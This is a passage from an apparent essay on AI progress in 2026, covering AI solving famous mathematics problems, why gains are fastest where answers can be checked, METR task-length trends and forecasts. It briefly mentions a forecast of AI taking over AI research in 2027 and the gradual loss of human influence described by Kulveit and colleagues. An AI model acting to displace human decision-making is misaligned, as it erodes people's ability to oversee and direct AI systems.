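Solving famous mathematical problems has had even less effect outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He expected some to follow once people, or AI systems, understood the new ideas well enough to use them elsewhere. The change within mathematics is already large, and Santens thinks mathematical research will have to undergo "a massive transformation". So a historical break can begin in one profession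 while everybody else carries on as before.

Part of the reason may be that AI is improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. Companies can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but good judgment is much harder to reward. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Many jobs depend on this kind of judgment, and bottlenecks outside AI add further delay.

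### What a few years of data cannot settle

The task-length data cannot yet show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four could be a one-time shift to faster exponential growth or the start of ever shorter doublings. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to ease, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research entirely in 2027. Another year of good measurements might decide between them, but the uncertainty in a single estimate already exceeds a year's growth. Even a long series can mislead, as the 1960 population formula did after fitting nearly two thousand years of data.

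The economic figures are just as hard to interpret. Small effects in 2026 could mean that AI will change little, or that firms need ten years to reorganize around it. GDP also doesn't show who makes the decisions, so it would give little warning of the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

At most 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems remain unsolved, and at the recent pace they would run out within about 13 months. The surge in solutions to problems on that list therefore has to end by about the start of 2028, even if AI keeps getting better at mathematics.
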